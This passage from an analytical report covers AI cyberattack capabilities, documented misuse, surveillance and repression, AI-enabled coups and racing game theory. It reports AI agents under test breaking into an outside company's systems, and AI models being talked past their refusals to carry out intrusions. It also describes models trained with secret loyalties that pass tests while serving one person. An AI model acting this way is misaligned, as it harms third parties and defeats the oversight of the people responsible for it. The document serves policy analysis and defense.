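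These simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. AISI gives the model access at the start. Nobody monitors the networks, which lack common defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but says it can't be sure whether the model can attack well-defended ones.

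### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models against its own safety policy, which sets a "Critical" threshold for the most dangerous cyber skills. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find zero-days and build working exploits for many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the threshold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI made Astra the first model to be rated Critical.

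OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests on current software, its model Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI limited access to these skills when it released the model, and most users get a version with stronger restrictions.

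The security company Irregular tested Astra together with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems at odds with the "Critical" rating, though the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's difficulty ratings are also rough, since Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones.

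Irregular's results on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, may be more relevant to defended networks. Astra succeeded in 52% of these tests, compared with 51% for its predecessor, while scores for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100% between the two models. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, networks with good monitoring will keep more of their protection than networks that rely on having few flaws.

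### How soon others catch up

OpenAI and Anthropic can block a customer who misuses a model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the cyber skills of closed models that were four to seven months older, compared with a gap of mostly six to ten months in 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

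If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, an equal of Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would have arrived between August and November. AISI warned against assuming this because the April models had improved so suddenly, and a later test by the British and American governments supports its caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. The gap may therefore be longer for the most advanced skills and short for routine ones, which are all an attacker needs to target a million small victims.

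### What attackers have done

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. They told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

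Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the detailed work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from studying a network to breaking in.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of AI work, one person could in principle supervise 24 targets at once. But Claude's reports during the campaign sometimes included passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the intruders had to check everything. That checking takes skilled labour, which raises the cost of each success.

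Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) explains that some independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because the company published no technical traces that others could use to confirm it. A breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 left much more for others to examine. The Israeli company Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent and later refused some requests, but it eventually carried out thousands of commands on government networks. Gambit said the attacker also got help from ChatGPT, while OpenAI said its tools had refused.

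Gambit reported the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that figure can't be a count of living victims. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied one. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its findings, so it had a reason to want attention. Later accounts raised the number of agencies to nine. Check Point Research says one person was responsible, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that it was a small group. In either case, very few people did work that would once have occupied a large team.

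Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and altered it if they did. A new detection method could once set spies back by weeks while they built new tools, but this kind of automation removes that delay.

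Other cases involved people with far fewer resources. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates. Their automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though AI models' findings are often overstated. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A single French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

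The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen access keys, so the keys' owners were billed for the activist's use of the model. Several criminals did the same with keys they found inside their victims' networks. These attackers paid almost nothing for the computing used in each attempt.

Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones. It sees only how people use its own models, and its accounts of how much Claude can do for attackers also advertise Claude's abilities. None of the cyberattacks involved its most capable models. In a separate review of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise AI agents, not for their technical skill. AI companies' own agents also caused incidents in 2026. In one, agents under test broke into an outside company's systems. These incidents were failures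 of control, not attacks that a user had ordered.

### Has AI changed cybercrime or only sped it up?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (January 2026) reported that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". The report summarises a meeting of about fifty experts on 17 July 2025, so its finding predates Anthropic's detection of the Chinese campaign by two months. The experts thought criminals had little reason to build new tools because they were already making plenty of money from deceptive emails, stolen passwords and known flaws.

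They were largely right about methods. The Chinese group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools, and most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords. After the meeting, though, attackers had to do less of the work themselves. That change is enough to explain the economic example, where the million small targets became worth attacking without any new method. Claims Journal also cites Amazon researchers who found that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in dozens of countries.

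A few well-documented cases can't show how much AI has added to cybercrime as a whole. Researchers would need to count attacks consistently over several years and identify the ones that AI made possible. Both are hard because victims often hide attacks, and an intrusion by an AI agent can look much like one by a person. AI now gives the best attackers more than incremental help, though its effect on most attackers may still be incremental.

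### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

An AI model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that made the software. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models to suggest that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits while investment is low and the defender benefits once it is high.

 

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws it found and the defender missed.

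| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Of these, flaws the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

While attackers and defenders each find only a few of a program's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools give attackers more flaws to use. Once both sides can find nearly all of them, defenders will already have fixed most of what attackers discover. AI could therefore make software more dangerous for some years and safer afterwards. But software changes all the time, and an article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, notes that programmers who use AI will sometimes produce insecure code, which would keep adding new flaws.

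The table also counts a flaw as fixed as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, the software's maker publishes a fix, called a patch, and every user has to install it. Attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong. Suppose they used to need 30 days to turn a patch into a working attack, and AI cuts this to one day. A bank that installs patches within three days used to be safe from these attacks and is now exposed for two days. A hospital that takes 60 days used to be exposed for 30 days and is now exposed for 59. Better tools for finding flaws don't help the hospital much if it can't switch off its machines to update them or has nobody to do it.

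Experts at the Federation's meeting thought that organisation and regulation held defenders back more than technology did. Security staff already receive more alerts than they can examine, and new tools bring integration costs and legal requirements. Well-staffed organisations can gain quickly. In a two-week exercise, engineers and security specialists at AISI used frontier models to search a copy of their own research platform and fixed several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. A small town's water utility has no such team, so AI could make the best-defended organisations safer while leaving poorer ones worse off. Cheap attacks also make those poorer organisations newly profitable targets.

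Another common strategy, protecting a network with several layers of imperfect defences, works less well when attacks are cheap enough to repeat many times. If each of five layers independently stops half of the intrusions that reach it, only about 3% get through. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 96% chance of getting through at least once, provided the defenders learn nothing from the failures. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described this danger in an opinion piece summarised in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Defenders who do learn from failed attempts can lower the attacker's odds, which is another reason to invest in monitoring.

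Withers thinks that AI has historically helped defenders but that more autonomous models could shift the balance towards attackers. Lohn doubts that there is a single balance. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), he collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker, nine that it favours the defender, and 48 claims about its general character. He then considers how AI would affect each and lists 44 likely effects, some of which help attackers and some defenders. This fits the evidence better than a single verdict does. A government that wants to reduce the danger should ask which organisations are falling behind, because an average across all of them would hide the weakly defended ones, such as hospitals.

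### How a cyber operation could lead to war

A government that suffers a serious cyberattack has to decide who did it, and may get this wrong. Investigators have often treated a skilled attack as a sign that a government was responsible, since few other groups could run a complex operation. Anthropic says that this sign is no longer reliable. Stolen access keys also make attackers harder to identify, because their activity appears to come from the key's owner. If criminals shut down a port during a military crisis, the government might wrongly blame its rival and retaliate.

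A government can also identify an intruder correctly but misjudge the intruder's purpose. An intruder in a power company's network may only be gathering information or may be preparing to cut off the electricity on the first day of a war, and the early steps look the same. Misjudgment is most dangerous in networks that serve nuclear forces, where the victim may fear losing the ability to retaliate.

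Damage can also spread further than the attacker intended. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware attacked organisations in Ukraine and then spread around the world. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and, by an American government estimate, caused more than $10 billion of damage. The United States and Britain later blamed Russia's military for the attack. An AI agent that chooses its own next steps could be even harder to contain than NotPetya.

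Most cyber operations have not started wars, and NotPetya did not start one between Russia and any of the other countries it harmed. Cyber operations rarely kill anyone, and victims can usually repair the damage. Leaders who don't want to respond with force can keep an attack secret or express doubt about who was responsible. They can also answer with sanctions, criminal charges or a cyber operation of their own. A state that has already decided to fight can often do damage more reliably with missiles.

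The best-known exception took place during fighting that had already begun. In May 2019, after what it described as a failed cyberattack on Israel, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas's hackers were using. The strike shows that a government may respond to a cyberattack with military force, but it is weak evidence of whether a cyberattack would start a war in peacetime.

This record of restraint comes from a period when the need for skilled labour kept serious operations fairly rare. If each serious incident between rivals had a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to war, ten incidents a year would create a yearly risk of about 0.1%, and 1,000 would create a risk of nearly 10%. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects could add to the number of incidents. Governments might get used to frequent attacks and react less to each one, which would lower the risk per incident. But they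 would have to keep judging correctly which attacks they could ignore, often with less time and weaker evidence of who was behind them. The voluntary rules that UN members have agreed for cyberspace don't settle which attacks can be ignored.

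## How AI lowers the cost of surveillance and repression

Cheap AI labour can help a secret police force as much as it helps a hacker. Both search other people's data for the few items they want, which used to require trained staff. A government can also order phone companies to hand over records, put cameras in the streets and jail the people it finds, which most hackers can't do.

### What holds a dictator back

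Surveillance takes many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in a country of roughly 16 million, or about one for every 60 inhabitants. A service that size is expensive, and it can also threaten the ruler because its members have the skills to organise a plot as well as uncover one.

Citizens who fear punishment also hide their views. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that this leaves a dictator unable to tell committed opponents, who might organise a protest, from moderates, who would only join one. The dictator therefore tends to buy off the moderates with benefits that go to everyone. As an invented example, suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 committed opponents. Giving every citizen benefits worth $100 a year would cost $1 billion a year. Jailing the opponents at $50,000 each would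 cost only $50 million, but the police have to find them first. Once surveillance identifies them, the dictator can arrest them and cut the benefits, which would leave citizens who are never arrested worse off too.

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces did not fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. But a single officer's refusal does not always stop a crackdown. Earlier that year, the commander of China's 38th Group Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and other officers carried out the crackdown.

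### How AI acts on these limits

AI lowers the cost of surveillance mainly by automating analysis. Suppose that 10 million people each send 50 messages a day and that a police officer can read 5,000 a day. Reading everything would take 100,000 officers, a workforce about the size of the Stasi. If a message averages 20 tokens and a small language model costs $0.10 per million tokens, the model can process them all for about $1,000 a day. It will misinterpret many messages, and the police would still have to obtain the messages.

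China already collects data on this scale. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes the "City Brain" of Shanghai's Pudong district, which in 2021 reportedly drew on at least 290,000 cameras. It helps officials manage rubbish collection and parking, and shares video with the police. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in the district, sought software that would raise an alarm when a crowd gathered, without specifying in the procurement document what kind of crowd.

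Censorship can stop a protest before the police have to respond. Chinese platforms use AI to scan posts and delete banned material within seconds. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own services, which has created a market for tools that make censorship cheaper. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell these tools to smaller firms. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still hire people for the political and cultural judgement that software lacks.

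AI can also reduce a ruler's dependence on people who might refuse orders. The Zhangjiang document called for software that would automatically enforce rules on parking and street trading, without an officer present. Police still have to make arrests in serious cases, but an order to arrest one organiser at home is much easier for an officer to accept than an order to shoot into a crowd. Autonomous weapons could eventually replace soldiers as well.

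### Why a dictator may accept mass errors

Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false matches when it searches for something rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 10 million people are organising protests. A system that catches 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people. About 99% of the people on its list are not organisers. The police can reduce false matches by making the system stricter, but it will then miss more organisers.

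| Setting | Organisers found | Organisers missed | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 990 | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 500 | 500 | about 1,000 |

A second, independent check as accurate as the loose setting would cut the list to about 980 organisers and 1,000 others. But real checks are rarely independent. Both might flag an organiser's cousin because the cousins talk on the phone every week.

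A fair court could not convict people based on such a list, but police could use it to narrow their search for people to question from 10 million to about 100,000, while missing only ten organisers.

Mistakes also don't necessarily weaken deterrence much. In the loose setting, an organiser has a 99% chance of ending up on the list and anyone else has a 1% chance, so staying out of politics is still much safer. The innocent people on the list may even make everyone else more cautious. Deterrence fails if the police punish so many people at random that obedience no longer offers protection.

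Chinese police in Xinjiang used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained 706 on criminal charges. The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabrications. If they are genuine, the authorities locked up most of the people on the list despite its length.

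### Does surveillance reduce unrest?

The best evidence on AI comes from a study of facial recognition in China, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). *AI-tocracy* combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of the contracts were between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

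Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had hardly changed before the unrest, which suggests that the police were responding to it.

It is harder to establish whether the technology works. Police buy most of it where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They identified the weather conditions that best predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether these conditions led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

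A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter, and by at least half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras. If good weather would normally bring eight extra incidents, it would bring about six with more AI and four or fewer with more AI and cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI that banks, schools and hospitals had bought. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

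The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, because the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The AI purchases weren't random like the weather, so prefectures with more AI may also have been more repressive in ways the economists couldn't measure. They also counted unrest from news reports, which a repressive local government might suppress. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

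Police spending on AI also helped the industry. Within two years of winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including software for ordinary businesses, and were three times as likely to export. Spending on repression seems to have funded some of this industry's innovation, although historians and economists often expect autocracy to stifle innovation.

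### More arrests and less welfare

Xu tested whether surveillance leads governments to replace benefits with arrests. He used the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that reached different counties at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

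Xu compared changes in about 3,000 counties before and after the police completed each phase. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6–11.6% more in counties where the first phase was complete than in the others. After the second phase, counties held about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, which nearly doubled the average of 0.13. Welfare spending and the number of hospital beds grew more slowly in the counties with more surveillance.

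These counties may have run out of money for welfare after paying the police. Xu thinks this is unlikely, because the shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security. By 2017 the difference in political prisoners had disappeared, possibly because the police had already jailed most active dissidents or because dissidents had learned to hide.

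The spending figures end in 2007, and the first phase used databases and keyword searches rather than modern AI. Xu's results are therefore better evidence of what governments do with more information than of what AI adds. If his theory is right, language models should strengthen that effect, because they can find signs of dissent that a keyword search would miss.

### Who buys surveillance technology

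China is the largest exporter of AI for surveillance, but far from the only one. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold to buyers in 136. Chinese companies made 250 of these sales and American companies 215. Established democracies made more purchases on average than autocracies and weak democracies (18 compared with 8.5), partly because democracies tend to be richer.

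Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also 7–10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in a year when their unrest was one standard deviation higher. They did not buy more before the unrest began, and established democracies did not buy more in response to unrest.

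Elections tended to become less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance systems during periods of unrest. But a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and rig elections, and the economists don't claim that one causes the other. Only one of the 21 countries that bought the most during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought the least. With so few countries, this difference could easily be due to chance. The data also come largely from companies' own announcements, so secret sales are missing.

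### Language models in policing and censorship

Chinese police forces began announcing uses of language models soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Ryan and colleagues report that by February Hangzhou was using R1 to help process data for its City Brain. Police in Weiyuan County said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. Prison officials in Fujian province said they were using DeepSeek to profile prisoners based on their communications, family background and risk assessments.

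Language barriers used to give some minorities a little protection, because few officials could read Uyghur or Tibetan and companies had little commercial reason to build good models for these languages. The Chinese government is now funding such models for the stated purpose of monitoring public opinion. According to ASPI, it also wants to use them to watch Uyghurs and Tibetans abroad.

In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop AI systems by 2025, although judges would still make the rulings. Shanghai has a system that helps handle criminal cases, but defence lawyers can't examine its algorithms or data, so a defendant would struggle to challenge a mistake. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

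Much of this evidence comes from announcements and procurement documents, which are better evidence of what officials want than of what their systems can do. Local police chiefs may also exaggerate to please Beijing, which is promoting AI throughout government. Ryan and colleagues say the use of generative AI in city surveillance is at a fairly early stage. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments, paid for their study.

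The evidence of censorship in the models themselves is stronger because outsiders can test them. Under a 2025 Chinese standard, developers must drop any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "undesirable", and test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The ASPI team showed Chinese models 200 politically sensitive images and found that the models censored pictures as well as text. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) cites research by Alex Colville of the China Media Project suggesting that the controls are getting tighter. People are less likely to notice what a chatbot has left out of an answer than that a censor has deleted a post.

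OpenAI has reported that some users tried to use its products for surveillance and repression. In February 2025 it said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 OpenAI said a user had asked for help planning a system to track the travel of Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. In February 2026 it reported that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to keep records of a campaign to intimidate critics abroad.

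In these cases people mostly used ChatGPT for office work such as planning, writing and fixing code, rather than for the surveillance itself. OpenAI can't see what they do with other companies' models. OpenAI also benefits from portraying Chinese AI as a tool of repression, since it competes with Chinese companies.

### Democracies and the limits that companies set

Democracies use similar technology, and its mistakes harm people there too. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and critics have found serious racial disparities in its assessments. Brazilian courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs to cope with their workload.

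Elected governments can deliberately target people for their opinions. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Ryan and colleagues therefore draw too neat a contrast when they treat intent as the crucial difference and argue that harm in democracies usually comes from neglect, while in China the government intends it.

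A more reliable difference is that people in democracies can challenge surveillance in court. In 2020 a British appeal court ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The police later resumed using it under new rules. Court cases take years, though, and people can't sue over surveillance they don't know about. Human rights treaties also let governments limit privacy for national security.

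Some AI companies set their own limits. Anthropic restricts the use of its models for domestic surveillance, and Semafor reported in September 2025 that the restriction had annoyed White House officials because it hindered contractors working for federal law enforcement. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

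The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance of Americans and that a company shouldn't decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Anthropic replied that the law was out of date. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Both sides have a point, because voters can't remove a chief executive who sets bad limits on military use, and Congress had not addressed the gap Anthropic described.

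Companies' limits on sales have little effect if buyers can go elsewhere. Beraja and colleagues note that three of the 23 American companies in their data had announced such limits, starting with Microsoft in 2018. China was selling disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies before 2018. Police can also use open-weight models, which their developers cannot control.

### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

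Small changes in a regime's yearly risk of collapse make a large difference over time. A dictatorship with a 5% chance of falling each year has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 1%, its chance of lasting 50 years would rise to about 60%.

Surveillance of ordinary citizens may not make a dictator much safer, because insiders are often more dangerous. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders removed about two-thirds of them. To be much safer, a dictator would also have to watch generals and ministers, or stop depending on them. Xu thinks digital surveillance already reduces the threat from insiders a little, because a ruler who can prevent protests needs the army less and so has less reason to fear it.

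In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a regime for extremely long periods. Dictators die, and their successors may have different aims. Mikhail Gorbachev, for instance, loosened the system that had promoted him. An AI system could store a precise record of the founder's aims, compare copies of itself to detect changes, and keep enforcing those aims for centuries.

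The argument assumes that AI can do nearly all the work of soldiers and officials, and that its makers can give it exactly the goals they want. Neither is true today. The regime would also have to survive foreign enemies, which may be difficult if freer countries innovate faster. A dictatorship without rivals would be much harder to remove, so the danger is greatest if one state gains a decisive strategic advantage.

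### How a small group could seize power

Advanced AI could also help someone overthrow a democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, points out that nobody can seize a country alone. Plotters need soldiers to take control of the streets and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did this work, a few people could seize power without broad support.

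The simplest way would be for a head of state to fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. He could justify each step as a way to save money or keep up with a rival. By the time he gave an illegal order, there would be few people left who could refuse it.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. An AI company's chief executive or a skilled engineer could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve that person when an opportunity came. If the company used that model to develop later ones, the model could pass its loyalty on to them. An army that bought these systems for their quality might never know whom they would obey in a crisis.

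Davidson and colleagues also warn that if AI research speeds up sharply, the leaders of one company or government project could briefly have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion and military planning. The small number of frontier companies makes this more plausible. To prevent it, Davidson and colleagues want several institutions to share access to the most capable systems, developers to build models that refuse to help with a coup, and auditors to search models for hidden loyalties.

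The argument that AI makes repression easier depends heavily on how much of the work AI can take over. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers carried out their orders reluctantly, and lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law within about three hours. Better planning software would not have changed the soldiers' minds. Robots might have kept the lawmakers out, but no army today could replace its troops with them.

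Secrecy would also be difficult, because many engineers work on a frontier model and any of them who noticed the hidden training could expose it. This protection weakens as companies hand more of the research to AI. Rival companies and other parts of the government would probably have capable systems too, unless the plotters had a long lead.

Coups also depend on which side officers expect to win. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) describes coups as contests in which most officers want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, often by taking over a broadcasting station. AI-generated messages could help them do this, but the government could use the same tools to make the coup look like a failure.

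### Why AI may disappoint autocrats

People who know that software is reading their messages write what they think is safe, so the more effectively a regime punishes dissent, the less its data show what citizens think. Arrests can make the problem worse. If the police arrest the people a system lists and record each arrest as a success, the next system trained on those records will repeat the first one's mistakes. *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI could deepen autocrats' false beliefs in this way, while democracies have a free press and elections to correct such errors.

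*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, accepts that AI can make repression cheaper and more precise in the short run, but doubts that it can predict dissent across a whole society. In China, according to the essay, this weakness leads to "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control and then abruptly loosen it. The trade-off in the earlier table may explain why, since a loose setting, which flags more people, angers 100,000 innocent people and overloads the police, while a strict one lets half the organisers go free. The essay also describes a "panopticon bluff", in which a regime gains from citizens believing that it sees everything, so opponents can weaken it by showing that it doesn't.

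Surveillance can even encourage protest. In the theoretical model in Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent*, surveillance frightens citizens because they expect a better-informed government to repress more. But if citizens also have public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and give them more reason to act. The paper shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

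Surveillance did not prevent China's "White Paper" protests of November 2022, but it may have made people more reluctant to join later protests. People in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, and within weeks the government had dropped most of its restrictions, though the virus was also spreading out of control. The police then tracked down protesters at home, including some who had covered their faces.

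Autocrats also have reason to fear the models. A chatbot can give so many different answers that its developer can test only a small share of them for political mistakes. Controls strict enough to stop it from criticising the government may also make it less useful. China has still developed strong models, so the problem seems manageable so far. The danger to a regime would be much greater if it let AI command troops and could not be sure the system would obey.

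Finally, a ruler has to trust the people who run the technology. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to Zhengzhou to demand their frozen savings. Local officials turned more than 1,300 people's Covid health codes red, which stopped them from moving freely. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials. Local officials had protected themselves from embarrassment with a system Beijing built to control a disease. A security chief who controls a national surveillance system could also abuse it, by hiding a plot from the ruler or inventing one to get rid of a rival. The ruler could set up a second system to watch the first, but would then have to trust whoever ran that one.

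## Why rival states struggle to agree on limits and check them

A government cannot dismiss a rival state the way a ruler can dismiss a security chief he distrusts. Any agreement between rival states to limit AI therefore depends on each side wanting to keep it and being able to tell whether the other side is keeping it.

### A race with a chance of catastrophe

In the race game, states A and B each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. If any racing, by one state or both, has a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with 0, then on average racing alone is worth 4(1 − *q*) and racing together is worth 2(1 − *q*) to each state.

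If B holds back, A gets 3 from restraint and 4(1 − *q*) from racing. These are equal when *q* is 0.25. Below that, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Above it, neither gains by breaking an agreement to hold back, so mutual restraint is stable.

But mutual racing is stable too. If B races, the danger exists whatever A does, so A gets 2(1 − *q*) by racing and half that by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each state will hold back only if it is confident that the other will.

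| Outcome | *q* = 10% | *q* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 3.6 for the racer, 0.9 for its rival | 2.4 for the racer, 0.6 for its rival |
| Both race | 1.8 each | 1.2 each |

At a 40% risk, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. At 30%, A needs to be about 78% sure. Verification can therefore make restraint possible by raising this confidence, but it isn't enough on its own if a government thinks the risk is only 10%, because that government would race even if it were certain its rival was holding back.

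States may also disagree about how large the risk is, and so about whether racing is worth it. If state A puts the risk at 10% and state B puts it at 40%, A will race, and B will then race too. B can try to persuade A that the danger is greater, but A knows that B has a reason to exaggerate, because B would benefit from A's restraint.

The 25% threshold comes from invented payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12, because the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage, a state would accept a risk of up to 75%. If it were worth only 3.3, the threshold would fall to 9%. Surveys can't establish which payoff is realistic. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 below 25%, but its definition of catastrophe included financial losses that a large state could survive.

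The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racing state independently had a probability *q* of causing the catastrophe, a state could reduce the total risk by stopping alone. It would prefer to stop once *q* passed 50%, even if its rival kept going.

### How rivals cut corners on safety

Real developers can also race a little faster by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

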